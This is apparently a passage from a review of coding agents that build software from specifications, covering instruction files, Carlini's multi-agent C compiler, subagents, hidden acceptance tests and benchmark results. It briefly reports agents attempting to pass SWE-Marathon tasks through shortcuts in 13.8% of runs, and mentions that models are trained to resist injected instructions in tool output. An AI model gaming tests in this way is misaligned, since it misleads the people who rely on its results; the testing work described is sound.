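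Including more kinds of content did not reliably improve the results. GPT-5.4 did best with files that contained steps for rebuilding the library, but only 16% of the versions it produced with them passed every test. Each combination had just one run per library, so small differences between them mean little. Still, the experiment suggests that a general instruction file is a poor substitute for the precise specifications and tests discussed in the previous section.

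There is less evidence about how long an instruction file should be. A common recommendation is to keep CLAUDE.md under about 300 lines, but *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that this limit did not come from a controlled comparison. Gloaguen and colleagues found that length had no significant effect on success. They recommend including only requirements that the README does not already cover, such as unusual conventions.

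### When the file is out of date

The agent's readiness to follow instructions becomes a problem when the instructions are wrong. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey of 441 company repositories in which developers had never modified 73.8% of the configuration files for AI tools. In another survey, of 356 public repositories, 23.0% had instruction files that mentioned code that no longer existed.

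Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might call for `print` while the code used a logging library. They then asked agents to add a feature. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of the choices between the two conventions.

Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still usually followed the file. Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, mentioned the conflict in 2 of 80 runs. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

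The likely reason is that the harness presents AGENTS.md as instructions but the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority than instructions, so that a malicious sentence in a web page or file cannot take control of the agent. The model therefore gives an old coding convention in AGENTS.md more weight than the code that replaced it.

Adding one sentence to the user's instruction file raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. The sentence instructed the agent to follow the conventions in the existing code if the documentation disagreed, and to report every inconsistency. All 160 runs with the sentence passed their tests.

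Xu and Wu tested the sentence only in cases where the file was out of date, and it could do harm in a project that is still growing. Suppose the owner of confget decides that duplicate settings should cause an error and documents this, but the code still prints the first value. In that case the code is wrong, not the documentation. It would be safer to apply the sentence only to documents that describe the current code, and to keep requirements for future code in separate documents.

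### OpenAI's account of a product grown from an empty repository

The OpenAI post *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a much larger attempt to keep documentation useful to agents, by a team that built an internal product without writing any code by hand. (The post is separate from Barbaste and colleagues' paper of the same name.) The team started with an empty repository in late August 2025, and Codex with GPT-5 generated the initial structure from a small set of existing templates.

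Five months later the repository had about a million lines, including the product, infrastructure, internal tools and documentation. Three engineers, later seven, had directed Codex through roughly 1,500 merged pull requests. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product. Lopopolo estimates that the work would have taken ten times as long by hand, but the team did not build a manual version to compare.

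The team first tried putting all its guidance in one large AGENTS.md. The file crowded out the task and the relevant code, quickly went out of date, and was hard to check automatically. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents:

```
AGENTS.md             short guide to the other documents
ARCHITECTURE.md       main parts of the system and their layers
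docs/
  design-docs/        design decisions, with an index
  exec-plans/         active and completed plans, known technical debt
  generated/          database structure
  product-specs/      required behaviour
  references/         guides to outside tools and libraries
  QUALITY_SCORE.md    grades for each part of the product
```

Plans for complex work include logs of progress and decisions, because an agent cannot access a decision that exists only in a chat thread or someone's memory.

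Automatic checks confirm that the documents have the right structure and links. An agent also regularly looks for documentation that no longer matches the code and proposes corrections. This addresses the source of the problem that Xu and Wu studied, but it relies on the agent noticing the mismatch and correctly deciding whether to change the documentation or the code.

The team also turned many written rules into code. Each part of the product has a fixed series of layers, and a checking program rejects code that depends on a layer in the wrong direction. The error message explains how to fix the problem, so the agent gets guidance when it needs it. Agents still copied weak patterns from existing code. The engineers initially spent every Friday cleaning up the code, then moved much of that work to recurring agent tasks.

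The post is OpenAI's account of its own product and does not compare documentation layouts. It can't show how much the documents contributed compared with the engineers, the automatic checks or the other tools. Lopopolo warns against expecting the same results in other repositories without similar investment, and says the team does not yet know how coherent the architecture will remain over several years.

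Confget would need very little of this. Its instruction file would probably need only a few lines giving the build and test commands. Separate plans and automatic documentation checks become worth the effort when the work runs over many sessions and nobody can easily remember which documents are still accurate.

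## Running a build for days or weeks

A build that lasts for days passes through many agent sessions, and each new session starts with only what earlier ones left in the repository. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that sixteen agents had written a C compiler this way in two weeks, with a researcher supplying the tests and the harness. In controlled experiments later that year, several agents usually scored only slightly higher than one, at about three times the cost, and a single agent often stopped while many hidden tests still failed.

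### Anthropic's C compiler experiment

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini describes having a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions for a processor. The agents had to write it from scratch in Rust, and it had to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Opus 4.5 had already produced a C compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project.

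Each agent ran inside a simple loop:

```
repeat forever:
    start a new Claude session in a fresh container
    give it the standing prompt
    wait for the session to end
```

The prompt told Claude to break the problem into small pieces, track what it was working on, decide what to do next, and continue until the result was perfect. The loop always started another session, so an agent could not stop the work by declaring the project finished, although one accidentally ended its own loop with a command that killed the script. Every session began with an empty conversation, so Carlini had the agents keep README and progress files up to date. Agents stuck on a bug often listed the approaches that had already failed.

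The sixteen agents each worked on their own copy of the repository and uploaded finished changes to a shared one. To claim a task, an agent added a small text file, called a lock, to a shared folder:

```
current_tasks/
  parse_if_statement.txt
  codegen_function_definition.txt
```

No agent managed the others. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system git accepted the first claim, and the second agent had to choose another task. After finishing a task, an agent merged in the others' changes, uploaded its own and released its claim. Merge conflicts were frequent, but Carlini found that Claude could resolve them.

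He spent most of his effort on the tests and other feedback. The test program printed a few lines at most and sent the details to a log file. The log put each error and its reason on one line so that an agent could find it with a simple search. Left alone, agents would spend hours running tests, so he added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could see whether a change had broken something, and the different agents' samples together covered the whole suite.

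### One blocked task and sixteen agents

At first the work was easy to divide, because each agent could take a different failing test. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent tried to compile a different open-source project, such as SQLite or Redis. Then they tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is effectively one enormous test. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so having sixteen of them didn't help.

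Carlini got around this with GCC, an existing open-source compiler. A single kernel build can mix source files compiled by two compilers, so his new test script compiled a random majority of the files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, Claude's compiler had compiled its files correctly. If it didn't, the script could move some of those files to GCC and try again.

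Suppose one agent's share is 64 files, and Claude's compiler translates one of them wrongly. The agent moves 32 of the files to GCC. If the kernel now works, the bad file is among those 32; otherwise it is among the rest. Halving the suspect files this way finds the bad one in six builds. An agent with a different random share will probably find a different bug, so the two can work at the same time. Some failures appeared only when Claude's compiler handled two particular files together, and finding those pairs took a further search.

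### What the compiler could do, and what Carlini supplied

Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote a compiler in about 100,000 lines of Rust. They used 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens, which cost just under $20,000. The compiler can build a bootable Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It also compiles PostgreSQL, FFmpeg and the game Doom, and passes 99% of most compiler test suites, including GCC's torture tests, which are designed to expose compiler bugs.

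Claude's compiler could not replace GCC, though. An x86 computer starts in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux limits the code for that stage to 32 KB. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 KB, so GCC compiles this part of the kernel instead. Claude's assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into an executable file, were still somewhat buggy, and Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration. Even with every optimisation turned on, Claude's compiler produces less efficient code than GCC does with none.

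Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but did not fully succeed. New features and bug fixes frequently broke things that had worked, even though he had added automatic checks on each commit to prevent this. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities.

harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026), an independent comparison of the two compilers, describes the human role as guiding the process by writing test cases. Carlini's own account includes considerably more:

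- the goal and parts of the design, such as an intermediate form of the code that allows several rounds of optimisation
- the loop, the containers and the locking scheme
- test suites, checking programs and build scripts for real projects, plus new tests for mistakes he saw the agents making
- the GCC method, once the agents were stuck on the kernel
- special jobs for some agents, such as merging duplicate code, criticising the design or maintaining the documentation

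The agents wrote the code, but a person noticed when the whole team was stuck and reorganised the work, so the "almost" in the title of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) is fair. Chris Lattner, the engineer behind the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He thinks design and stewardship become more important as agents automate coding.

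### Whether later models have gone further

As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of Carlini's task with a later model. Parts of the ceiling may have moved quickly, since harshanu.space was already describing the compiler as having its own assembler and linker three days after the announcement. The closest later project is jcc, another C compiler in Rust, which Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution*, built with a much cheaper model:

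| | Claude's compiler (February 2026) | jcc (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| Running time | Two weeks | 123.4 hours |
| Agent sessions | Nearly 2,000 | 1,019 |
| Cost of tokens | Just under $20,000 | $44.38 |
| Rust code | About 100,000 lines | 219,676 lines |
| Processors | x86, ARM, RISC-V | x86 |
| Test suites | 99% on most, including GCC's torture tests | 220 of 220 in c-testsuite; 32 of 36 LLVM tests |
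| Real software in the tests | Linux, PostgreSQL, FFmpeg, SQLite and others | SQLite, LZ4 |

jcc cost much less, but its tests did not include the Linux kernel, where Carlini's agents had the most trouble. Its lower cost therefore doesn't show that a cheap model can now do the same job.

Huang and colleagues have some evidence on whether new work breaks old work. They compiled the same 100 randomly generated C programs with successive versions of jcc. An early version passed 61, repairs raised this to 93, and a later revision still passed all 93. (The other seven ran out of time even with Clang, an established compiler.) In their system, each agent works in a separate copy of the repository and is responsible for one folder. A parent agent reviews the change and the test results before accepting it. One later check on 100 programs is limited evidence, but it shows that the repairs still worked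 after further changes.

Newer models have also gone further on other large programs. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) reports runs of up to 20 hours on three difficult ProgramBench tasks, in which a single agent's median score was 75.2% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 92.2% with GPT-6.1 Sol. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) covers a longer effort, in which parallel agents worked for six weeks, although they were porting a finished compiler to another language. Other well-known agent projects include a web browser by Cursor's agents and a port of Bun, a JavaScript runtime.

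### Fresh sessions

Carlini's loop cleared the conversation between sessions, and Lyu and colleagues tested whether this helps. On the same three tasks, they started from the code that a single agent had written in 8 to 12 hours, by which time its score was rising only slowly. One agent continued from that code by resuming the old session and relying on compaction, while another continued from the same code but started a new session every three hours.

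The agents in new sessions made faster progress during the first hour than the resumed agents in all six comparisons, which covered three tasks and two models. Five of the six pairs ended with similar scores. The exception was GPT-6.1 Sol's work on delta, a tool for viewing the differences between files. The resumed agent spent its first hour on syntax highlighting, the one open item in its notes, and six hours later it still passed the same tests. The agents in new sessions read the notes and the manual, tried a range of options and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour.

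Clearing the conversation is safe only if the repository contains what the next session needs. Huang and colleagues showed that a repository can contain enough for even another model to continue the work. DeepSeek V4 Flash extended a different version of jcc, written by GLM 5.2, without seeing any of the earlier conversations. It had the code, the tests, and a file in each folder explaining what that part of the project had to do.

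The delta run also suggests that an agent with one item left on its task list may keep working on that item while other features remain untested. A standing task to compare untested features with the specification or reference program would help prevent this.

### When to stop

An agent working without a loop often stops far too early. Lyu and colleagues read all 17 single-agent runs by GPT-5.6 Sol on seven hard ProgramBench tasks, and every one ended just after one of the agent's own checks passed. On skeema, a database tool, those checks never connected to a database.

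The researchers then added a sentence telling the agent to try the reference program's whole public interface, record the results, and check them all before finishing. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on the hard tasks by 6.7 points, compared with 8.8 points for letting it use subagents. But the median gain was only 1.3 points, so a few large improvements account for much of the average. The sentence did not help GPT-6.1 Sol, which already worked about twice as long before stopping.

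Continuing a build after progress has ended wastes money. Lyu and colleagues stopped their longest runs if, after the first eight hours, the best score had risen by less than 0.5% of the tests in the previous two hours. On a project with 800 tests, that means fewer than four new passes. This rule ended one run while its score was rising again.

When the score goes flat, it would make sense to try a fresh session before stopping, because the cause may be the old conversation rather than the model's limits, as it was on delta. The score should also come from tests hidden from the agent.

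### One agent or several

Codex and Claude Code let a main agent start subagents, which work in parallel on the same files but have their own conversations. Lyu and colleagues gave Codex 30 randomly chosen tasks from each of two benchmarks, with and without permission to do this:

| Benchmark and model | Score, one agent | Score, with subagents | Cost, one agent | Cost, with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
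| NL2Repo-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 | $11.56 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 |

The costs are averages per task, all at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Two runs of the same arrangement on one ProgramBench task typically differed by about 7 points, and a single task accounts for more than half of GPT-6.1 Sol's gain. One agent did at least as well as several at equal cost. Subagents similarly raised Claude Opus 5.5's average in Claude Code on ten ProgramBench tasks from 90.7% to 95.5%, at 3.1 times the cost.

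These runs usually lasted an hour or less, so they provide little evidence about a two-week build. In the longer runs on three tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol with subagents finished about 16 points ahead of the single agent on delta, level on a second task, and about 20 points behind on solar, a compiler for the Solidity language. On delta, the single agent put all 7,728 lines in one file, while the team divided its code among 22. Lyu and colleagues think this structure explains part of the lead, but they didn't test that directly. Long team runs with this model cost about $500 each on average.

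In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) found a clearer advantage for teams on ProgramBench, at three to seven times the cost. Their single agents made only about 20 tool calls per task, so some of the benefit may come from work that one agent would have done if it had continued. Samway and colleagues found the largest gains on easy tasks, whereas Lyu and colleagues found them on hard ones.

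Samway and colleagues found that a lead agent that used helpers only to explore the reference program, then wrote and tested the code itself, scored as well as one that used helpers throughout, at half the cost. Cheap models were good enough for this exploration, but they lowered the score when they wrote code. On Commit0, where the skeleton already supplies the plan, helpers were most useful for writing code.

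Parallel subagents can make coding agents worse at small repairs. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested three products with and without subagents across 354 tasks. Claude Code with Opus 5 solved 83% of the bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified without subagents and 59% with them. The results for whole repositories were mixed. On 26 NL2Repo-Bench tasks, subagents raised the number of full passes from 9 to 15 with Codex but lowered it from 15 to 12 with Kimi Code.

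### How parallel runs stall

In one run by Li and colleagues, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences. After 17.5 minutes, the main agent divided 22 commands among 20 subagents and waited for all of them to finish, assuming each could take up to two hours. Only two had reported back when time ran out. Five others had saved source files, but the main agent never combined or tested any of the work. The program built successfully and passed 92 of 440 tests. An agent working to its real deadline can collect finished parts as they arrive and reserve time to test them together.

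The opposite mistake is for the lead to submit before its helpers have finished. Samway and colleagues saw this when the lead could keep working alongside its helpers. With little guidance, such teams scored about 6 points lower than teams whose lead had to wait. Telling the lead to collect every report before finishing closed the gap.

Locks keep two agents off the same task, but they can't ensure that the finished parts fit together. In a test with an interpreter for the Lua language, Lyu and colleagues' main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. Two of the libraries needed access to the core's record of active function calls, but no agent was assigned to provide it. A version built by a single agent passed 76 tests that the multi-agent version failed, and the missing access affected 69 of them.

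A late edit can also break finished work. On solar, the main agent added an error check that rejected any string followed by a line break, a pattern found in every import line. It then ran 27 checks, all on one-line programs, and missed the problem. Two of 30 long runs with subagents ended with a program that didn't build, compared with none of 38 single-agent runs. One program passed 747 tests after two and a half hours but scored zero at the end because the final version didn't build.

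Frequent commits let the harness submit an earlier version if the newest is broken. To find one, the harness can build and test each commit in a clean copy and mark the latest that works.

### Harness updates during a run

A harness can be updated several times during a build that lasts for weeks. According to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, OpenAI released an average of 12.4 versions of Codex a week between April 2025 and February 2026, and most such tools update automatically or prompt users to update.

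To measure the effect of updates, the researchers tested 35 successive releases of Alibaba's Qwen Code with the same model on 50 bug-fixing tasks. The share of tasks solved ranged from 23% to 39%, with no clear improvement over time. Average token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest ones. One release used 52% more tokens than its predecessor from the day before and solved no more tasks. It had changed the search tools and how their results reached the model, and it had passed all the project's automatic checks.

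These were short repairs with a ten-minute limit, so the size of the effect on a long build is unknown. But a 52% rise in token use would exhaust a fixed token budget about a third sooner. It is safer to turn off automatic updates for the whole run and to test any necessary update on a copy of the project first.

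## Testing a project built from a written specification

In October 2026, the best agent on the Zero2Repo benchmark passed every hidden test on 15 of 17 projects. Two months earlier, the best model in a trial with 12 business applications passed 74% of the checks, and almost every online shop the models built could sell its last item twice. Both trials started from a written specification and an empty folder. The meaning of such scores depends on how the testers ran and checked the tests, and increasingly on whether the model had trained on similar tasks.

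### Keeping the tests away from the agent

An acceptance test decides whether the customer takes the finished project. If it runs on the agent's own machine, the customer may accept a program that works only there. In Zero2Repo, Yang and colleagues use a procedure that would also suit a private project:

1. The agent works for up to two hours in a container, an isolated environment that holds the specification and the necessary tools but no hidden tests.
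2. When the agent considers the project complete, it writes a one-line file to submit it. Ending the session without this file counts as a failure.
3. The harness copies the project folder into a fresh container with no network connection. Anything the agent installed or changed outside the folder stays behind.
4. Only then does the harness add the hidden tests and run them. The project must pass them all, and the agent never sees the results.

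Suppose confget finds its default settings file through an environment variable that the agent set during its session. The agent's own tests all pass, but the program fails in the fresh container, as it would on a customer's machine. Disconnecting the network similarly exposes a hidden dependence on an outside service.

A private test should also build the project from source in the fresh container, which Zero2Repo does not do. The build may need to download libraries first. *ProgramGym* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) uses two scripts for this when preparing programs for training. One downloads the dependencies, and the other compiles the program offline.

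### Checking the tests with faulty programs

Hidden tests are of little use if a broken program can pass them. Before releasing a task, the Zero2Repo team runs the tests on a correct program adapted from the original project, which must pass. The team then tries programs with deliberate defects, programs that take a forbidden shortcut, and an empty folder, all of which must fail. The same check for confget might use these:

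| Faulty version | Test that should reject it |
|---|---|
| Empty folder | Any test |
| Always prints 8080 | Look up `port` in a file where it is 9090 |
| Prints the first of two `port` lines | Expect an error for a duplicate setting |
| Prints an error for a missing setting but exits with code 0 | Check the exit code as well as the message |

If one of these versions passes, the suite needs another test. Ten of Zero2Repo's first 11 tasks needed more than one round of checking. In one case the tests accepted a program that broke a stated rule against input and output, and in another no test enforced a rule about status codes. One set of preinstalled tools included the original project, so an agent could have looked up the right answers there.

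A test's expected answers should be worked out independently of the program under test. For a library that signs messages, for example, Zero2Repo's tests calculate the correct signature separately. ProgramGym runs each test repeatedly to find those that give inconsistent results, and looks for weak tests, such as one that checks only that the program confget printed something.

A test report with no failures can be misleading if some tests never ran. For example, if a broken import prevents 300 of 500 tests from loading, the other 200 can all pass. *CodeTeam* (2026), which tested several agent systems on NL2Repo-Bench, distinguishes between runs that passed every test that loaded and runs that passed the whole suite. Each system made 520 attempts, and none passed a whole suite.

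The acceptance script should therefore check that the expected number of tests ran. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 20 very long tasks, does this for a rewrite of Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. The project must pass at least 3,000 tests and fail none. Before adding any task to the benchmark, the team also has an agent look for ways to pass without doing the work. Agents attempted shortcuts in 13.8% of the 1,300 later runs. None of the attempts the team identified earned credit, though its audit could have missed shortcuts that left no trace.

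### Zero2Repo's results

Yang and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 17 projects in Python, TypeScript, Go, C, C++ and Zig. They ran four of the models in two harnesses: OpenCode, and the one made by the model's own developer (Codex or Claude Code). These are the numbers of projects that passed every test, as of 18 October 2026:

| Model | Developer's harness | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
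| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 9 | 6 |

Changing the harness changed the scores of three of the four models by three projects each, but not always in the same direction. It's hard to tell how much of this is chance, because each combination attempted each project only once. GPT-6 Astra's results differed between harnesses on five projects, with Codex ahead on four and OpenCode on one. Five coin tosses would split at least that unevenly three times in eight. On the four projects where OpenCode was behind, its runs failed 15 of 1,559 tests in total. Still, these results don't rule out a real effect of this size.

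Across all 18 combinations, 134 of the 306 runs succeeded and 172 did not:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Passed every hidden test | 134 |
| Passed at least 90% but not all | 95 |
| Passed less than 90% | 26 |
| Reached the two-hour limit | 28 |
| Ended without submitting | 19 |
| Reached a token limit while reasoning | 3 |
| Hidden tests interrupted | 1 |

Most of the 121 failed runs with a complete test result came close to passing. Ninety-five passed at least 90% of the tests, and 23 passed at least 99%. In one failed run, Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode passed 387 of 388 tests for a tool that detects patterns in prose.

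The other 51 unsuccessful runs never got a complete test result, so their scores of zero don't measure the quality of the code. Qwen3.8 Max solved all six of the projects it submitted, out of 17 in total. It ran out of time on ten others and ended one session without submitting. More time might have raised its score considerably. By contrast, every run by a GPT-6 or Claude model got a complete result, so those agents mainly needed to check their work against the specification more thoroughly before submitting.

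No combination passed all 320 tests for the navigation filter, a C program that estimates position and movement from sensor readings. The best attempt passed 316, but several others passed only about half.

Seventeen projects, nine of them in Python, are too few to support a ranking of languages. The first 11 projects are well known, so the models had probably seen their code in training. Runs on those 11 succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 31% on the other six, though those six may just be harder.

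Most of the projects are libraries or command-line tools. Success with these may not carry over to larger systems, where agents scored far lower in Jin and colleagues' benchmark.

### The arithmetic of a full pass

A project can pass nearly every test and still have little chance of passing them all. If a suite has 500 independent tests and the project has probability p of passing each one, its chance of a full pass is p<sup>500</sup>:

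| Chance of passing each test | Expected number of failures | Chance of a full pass |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99.99% | 0.05 | 95% |

A model whose average test score rises from 99% to 99.9% goes from almost never delivering a complete project to delivering one more than half the time. This can make progress look sudden on benchmarks that count only projects that pass every test.

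Real tests are not independent, because one mistake often breaks several at once. In the Lua interpreter from the previous section, a single missing connection between two parts affected 69 tests. As a simple example, the 500 tests might cover 50 features with ten tests each, where each feature has a 99% chance of passing all ten and a 1% chance of failing all ten. The average score would still be 99%, but the chance of a full pass would be 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 61%, instead of the 0.7% for independent tests.

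Tests also vary in difficulty. If 499 tests are certain to pass and the last one has an even chance, the average score is 99.9% but the chance of a full pass is 50%. Zero2Repo's longest suite has 585 tests, and 7 of the 18 combinations passed all of them. Only 3 passed another suite with 197 tests. Neither the average score nor the number of tests is enough to work out how often an agent will deliver a complete project, which can only be measured by counting full passes over repeated runs.

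### What a solved project costs

Dividing the total cost of all 17 attempts by the number of full passes gives the cost per solved project, including what the agent spent on its failures:

| Model and harness | Total cost | Projects solved | Cost per solved project |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | $80.57 | 15 | $5.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, OpenCode | $195.69 | 14 | $13.98 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, OpenCode | $3.36 | 7 | $0.48 |

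DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is by far the cheapest, but GPT-6 Astra in Codex solved every project that DeepSeek solved, plus eight more. Those eight additional successes cost another $77.21, or $9.65 each.

A developer could try the cheap model first and give Astra only the ten projects that failed. If Astra's cost were the same for every project, this would reduce the total from about $81 to $51 and still solve 15. The real saving would probably be smaller, since harder projects tend to take more work. The saving also depends on an acceptance test that can identify the failures. None of these figures includes the cost of preparing the specification and tests.

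### Products without an exact expected output

A TOML reader has one right answer for each input, but an online shop can have many acceptable designs. Its users also need to be able to find the right buttons, which ordinary tests may not check. SWE-Marathon (Desai et al.) addresses this by having a second agent try to use some of the applications in a browser. One chat application passed all its ordinary tests, but the browser agent found that new users couldn't get past the registration window.

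In *SWE-Marathon-Ext*, Chauhan, Varia and colleagues (2026) at the company Mercor applied this method to 12 business applications modelled on products such as Calendly, Shopify and Notion. For each application, experts wrote a specification, a reference version, 39 to 187 ordinary tests, and a list of things a user should be able to do in the browser. The researchers gave eight models three attempts at each application, all in the same harness, for 288 runs in total.

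The reference version had to score 100% in three separate grading runs, which shows that a good application can pass. Chauhan and colleagues do not describe a similar check with faulty applications, so it is less clear how many defects the browser agent might miss.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average share of checks passed, at 74%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 73%, Grok 4.5 at 67% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 65%. The other four models scored between 27% and 42%. Newer models have appeared since. The 74% average is not comparable with GPT-6 Astra's result on Zero2Repo, which is a count of full passes (15 out of 17).

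The score is the average of the ordinary tests and the browser checks, which can hide a very low result on one of them. On the HubSpot task, a customer management system, GPT-5.5 passed about 85% of the ordinary tests but only 14% of the browser checks, because users could not reach many of the features. Its average was still about 50%. SWE-Marathon uses the lower of the two results, which is a better guide to whether a customer could use the product. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes had the opposite problem, where the screen showed that an action had succeeded but the stored data was wrong or unchanged.

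Many of the defects would not appear in a short demonstration with one user:

| Application | Defect | Attempts with the defect |
|---|---|---|
| Shopify | Two shoppers can both buy the last item | 22 of 24 |
| Calendly | Two people can book the same time | 16 of 24 |
| Calendly | Offers a time that does not exist on the day the clocks go forward | 18 of 24 |
| Notion | Accepts a malformed date or an invalid choice | 23 of 24 |
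| Figma | One account can open another's private workspace | 18 of 24 |

Tests of rules about time failed most often, at 57%. The failure rate was 50% for simultaneous or repeated requests and 37% for invalid or forbidden ones. Anyone deciding whether to accept a similar product should therefore test the dates when the clocks change, send two conflicting requests at once, and try to open one user's data from another's account.

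Chauhan and colleagues also report large gaps between basic features and each product's core capability, such as pass rates of 84% and 33% for Calendly. But they compared each product's best-scoring group of tests with its worst, so some gap was bound to appear. For HubSpot, Zapier and Notion, the low figures (0%, 0% and 2%) also equal the pass rates for interface tests, so they may reflect features that users couldn't reach more than difficult business logic. The counts of specific defects are stronger evidence than these gaps.

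Mercor has a commercial interest in this subject. It says in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* that it supplies evaluations and training environments to AI laboratories.

### When benchmark tasks become training tasks

Like a benchmark task, a training environment for a coding agent needs instructions, a place to work, and tests that score the result. A developer can train the model to imitate runs that scored well, or use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

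Several research teams turned thousands of open-source projects into such environments during 2026. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeNovoSWE*, used detailed documentation as the starting material. The ProgramGym tasks start from a reference program, and the RepoFactory system in *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) produces written specifications. All three teams then trained a fairly small model to imitate recorded runs:

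| Training tasks | Number of tasks | Benchmark | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeNovoSWE (June) | 4,818 | BeyondSWE-Doc2Repo | 5.8% | 47.2% |
| ProgramGym (October) | 1,648 | ProgramBench | 34.9% | 42.8% |
| RepoFactory (November) | 10,159 | NL2Repo-Bench | 23.8% | 46.4% |

RepoFactory left out projects that appear in established benchmarks, so the model was not simply training on the answers. But it practised the same kind of task as in NL2Repo-Bench, with a detailed specification, a list of public functions and hidden tests from a finished project. Its score rose by 22.6 points on NL2Repo-Bench and by an average of only about 5 points on four other coding benchmarks. Training the same model on six existing collections of software tasks left its NL2Repo-Bench score between 22.6% and 25.2%.

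After training, the RepoFactory model scored 46.4% on NL2Repo-Bench, compared with 45.1% for GPT-5.5. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which covers a wider range of command-line work, it scored 40.5%, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.5. Higher scores on specification-based benchmarks can therefore come from a narrow skill that helps users who can supply a similar specification, but may help much less when they have only a paragraph describing an idea.

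A better harness can raise scores too. In the ProgramGym study, a harness that splits the work into exploring the reference program, writing code and reviewing the code raised the untrained model's score from 34.9% to 55.7%. Adding the training to this harness raised the score to 56.3%. A company that introduces a new model and a new harness together may not know which one produced the improvement.

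Outsiders usually can't find out how much a commercial model has been trained on such tasks. Laboratories buy training environments from specialised companies, and even those companies often don't know how their customers use the environments, according to Epoch AI. Yang and colleagues have published Zero2Repo's tasks and hidden tests, and suggest using them for training. Later models may therefore have been trained on the benchmark. The team plans to add newer projects, and private ones where possible.

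A company choosing between agents can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing them on a few of its own specifications. It should keep the specifications and tests offline and run each agent several times.

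## Testing a program rebuilt from its behaviour

In some benchmarks, agents try to rebuild a program that they can run but whose source code they cannot read, and testers score the copy by comparing its output with the original's. In spring 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had a solve rate of 56% on one such benchmark, MirrorCode, but did not fully reproduce any of the 200 programs in another, ProgramBench. The most likely reason for the gap is that MirrorCode's agents could see about two thirds of the tests, though nobody appears to have tested this explanation on either benchmark. ProgramBench scores have since risen steeply.

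### Learning a program by running it

Suppose the owner of confget, the small settings tool, has lost its source code but still has the executable and the manual. The manual explains that `confget port settings.toml` prints the value of `port`. It doesn't cover everything a user might do, so the agent has to experiment:

| What the agent tries | What the original does | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
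| A setting that does not exist | Prints `no such setting: prot` and exits with code 3 | The exact wording and the exit code |
| A file with two `port` lines | Prints an error that names both lines | The copy must keep track of line numbers |
| A file containing `port = 0x1F90` | Prints 8080 | The original converts numbers before it prints them |

TOML allows hexadecimal numbers, so 8080 can also be written as 0x1F90. An agent that never tries a hexadecimal number may write a copy that prints `0x1F90`, which looks reasonable but is wrong. The copy must also reproduce the original's bugs.

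In ProgramBench, Yang and colleagues studied the sessions of four models and found that 23% to 34% of their actions involved running or inspecting the original program. The Claude models alternated between experimenting and writing code, while GPT-5.4 did nearly all its work in the first 30 turns.

This kind of task is also easier to score. To create a test, someone runs the original program on an input and records the output, so nobody has to decide what the right answer should be. But the output is only part of what users care about. ProgramBench does not measure speed or memory use, for example, so a copy could pass every test and still be far slower than the original.

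### How MirrorCode works

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, created MirrorCode with METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems. METR also funded the project (Rein, 2026, *MirrorCode*). The benchmark has 25 command-line programs, including Unix utilities, bioinformatics tools, programming language interpreters, and compression and cryptography software.

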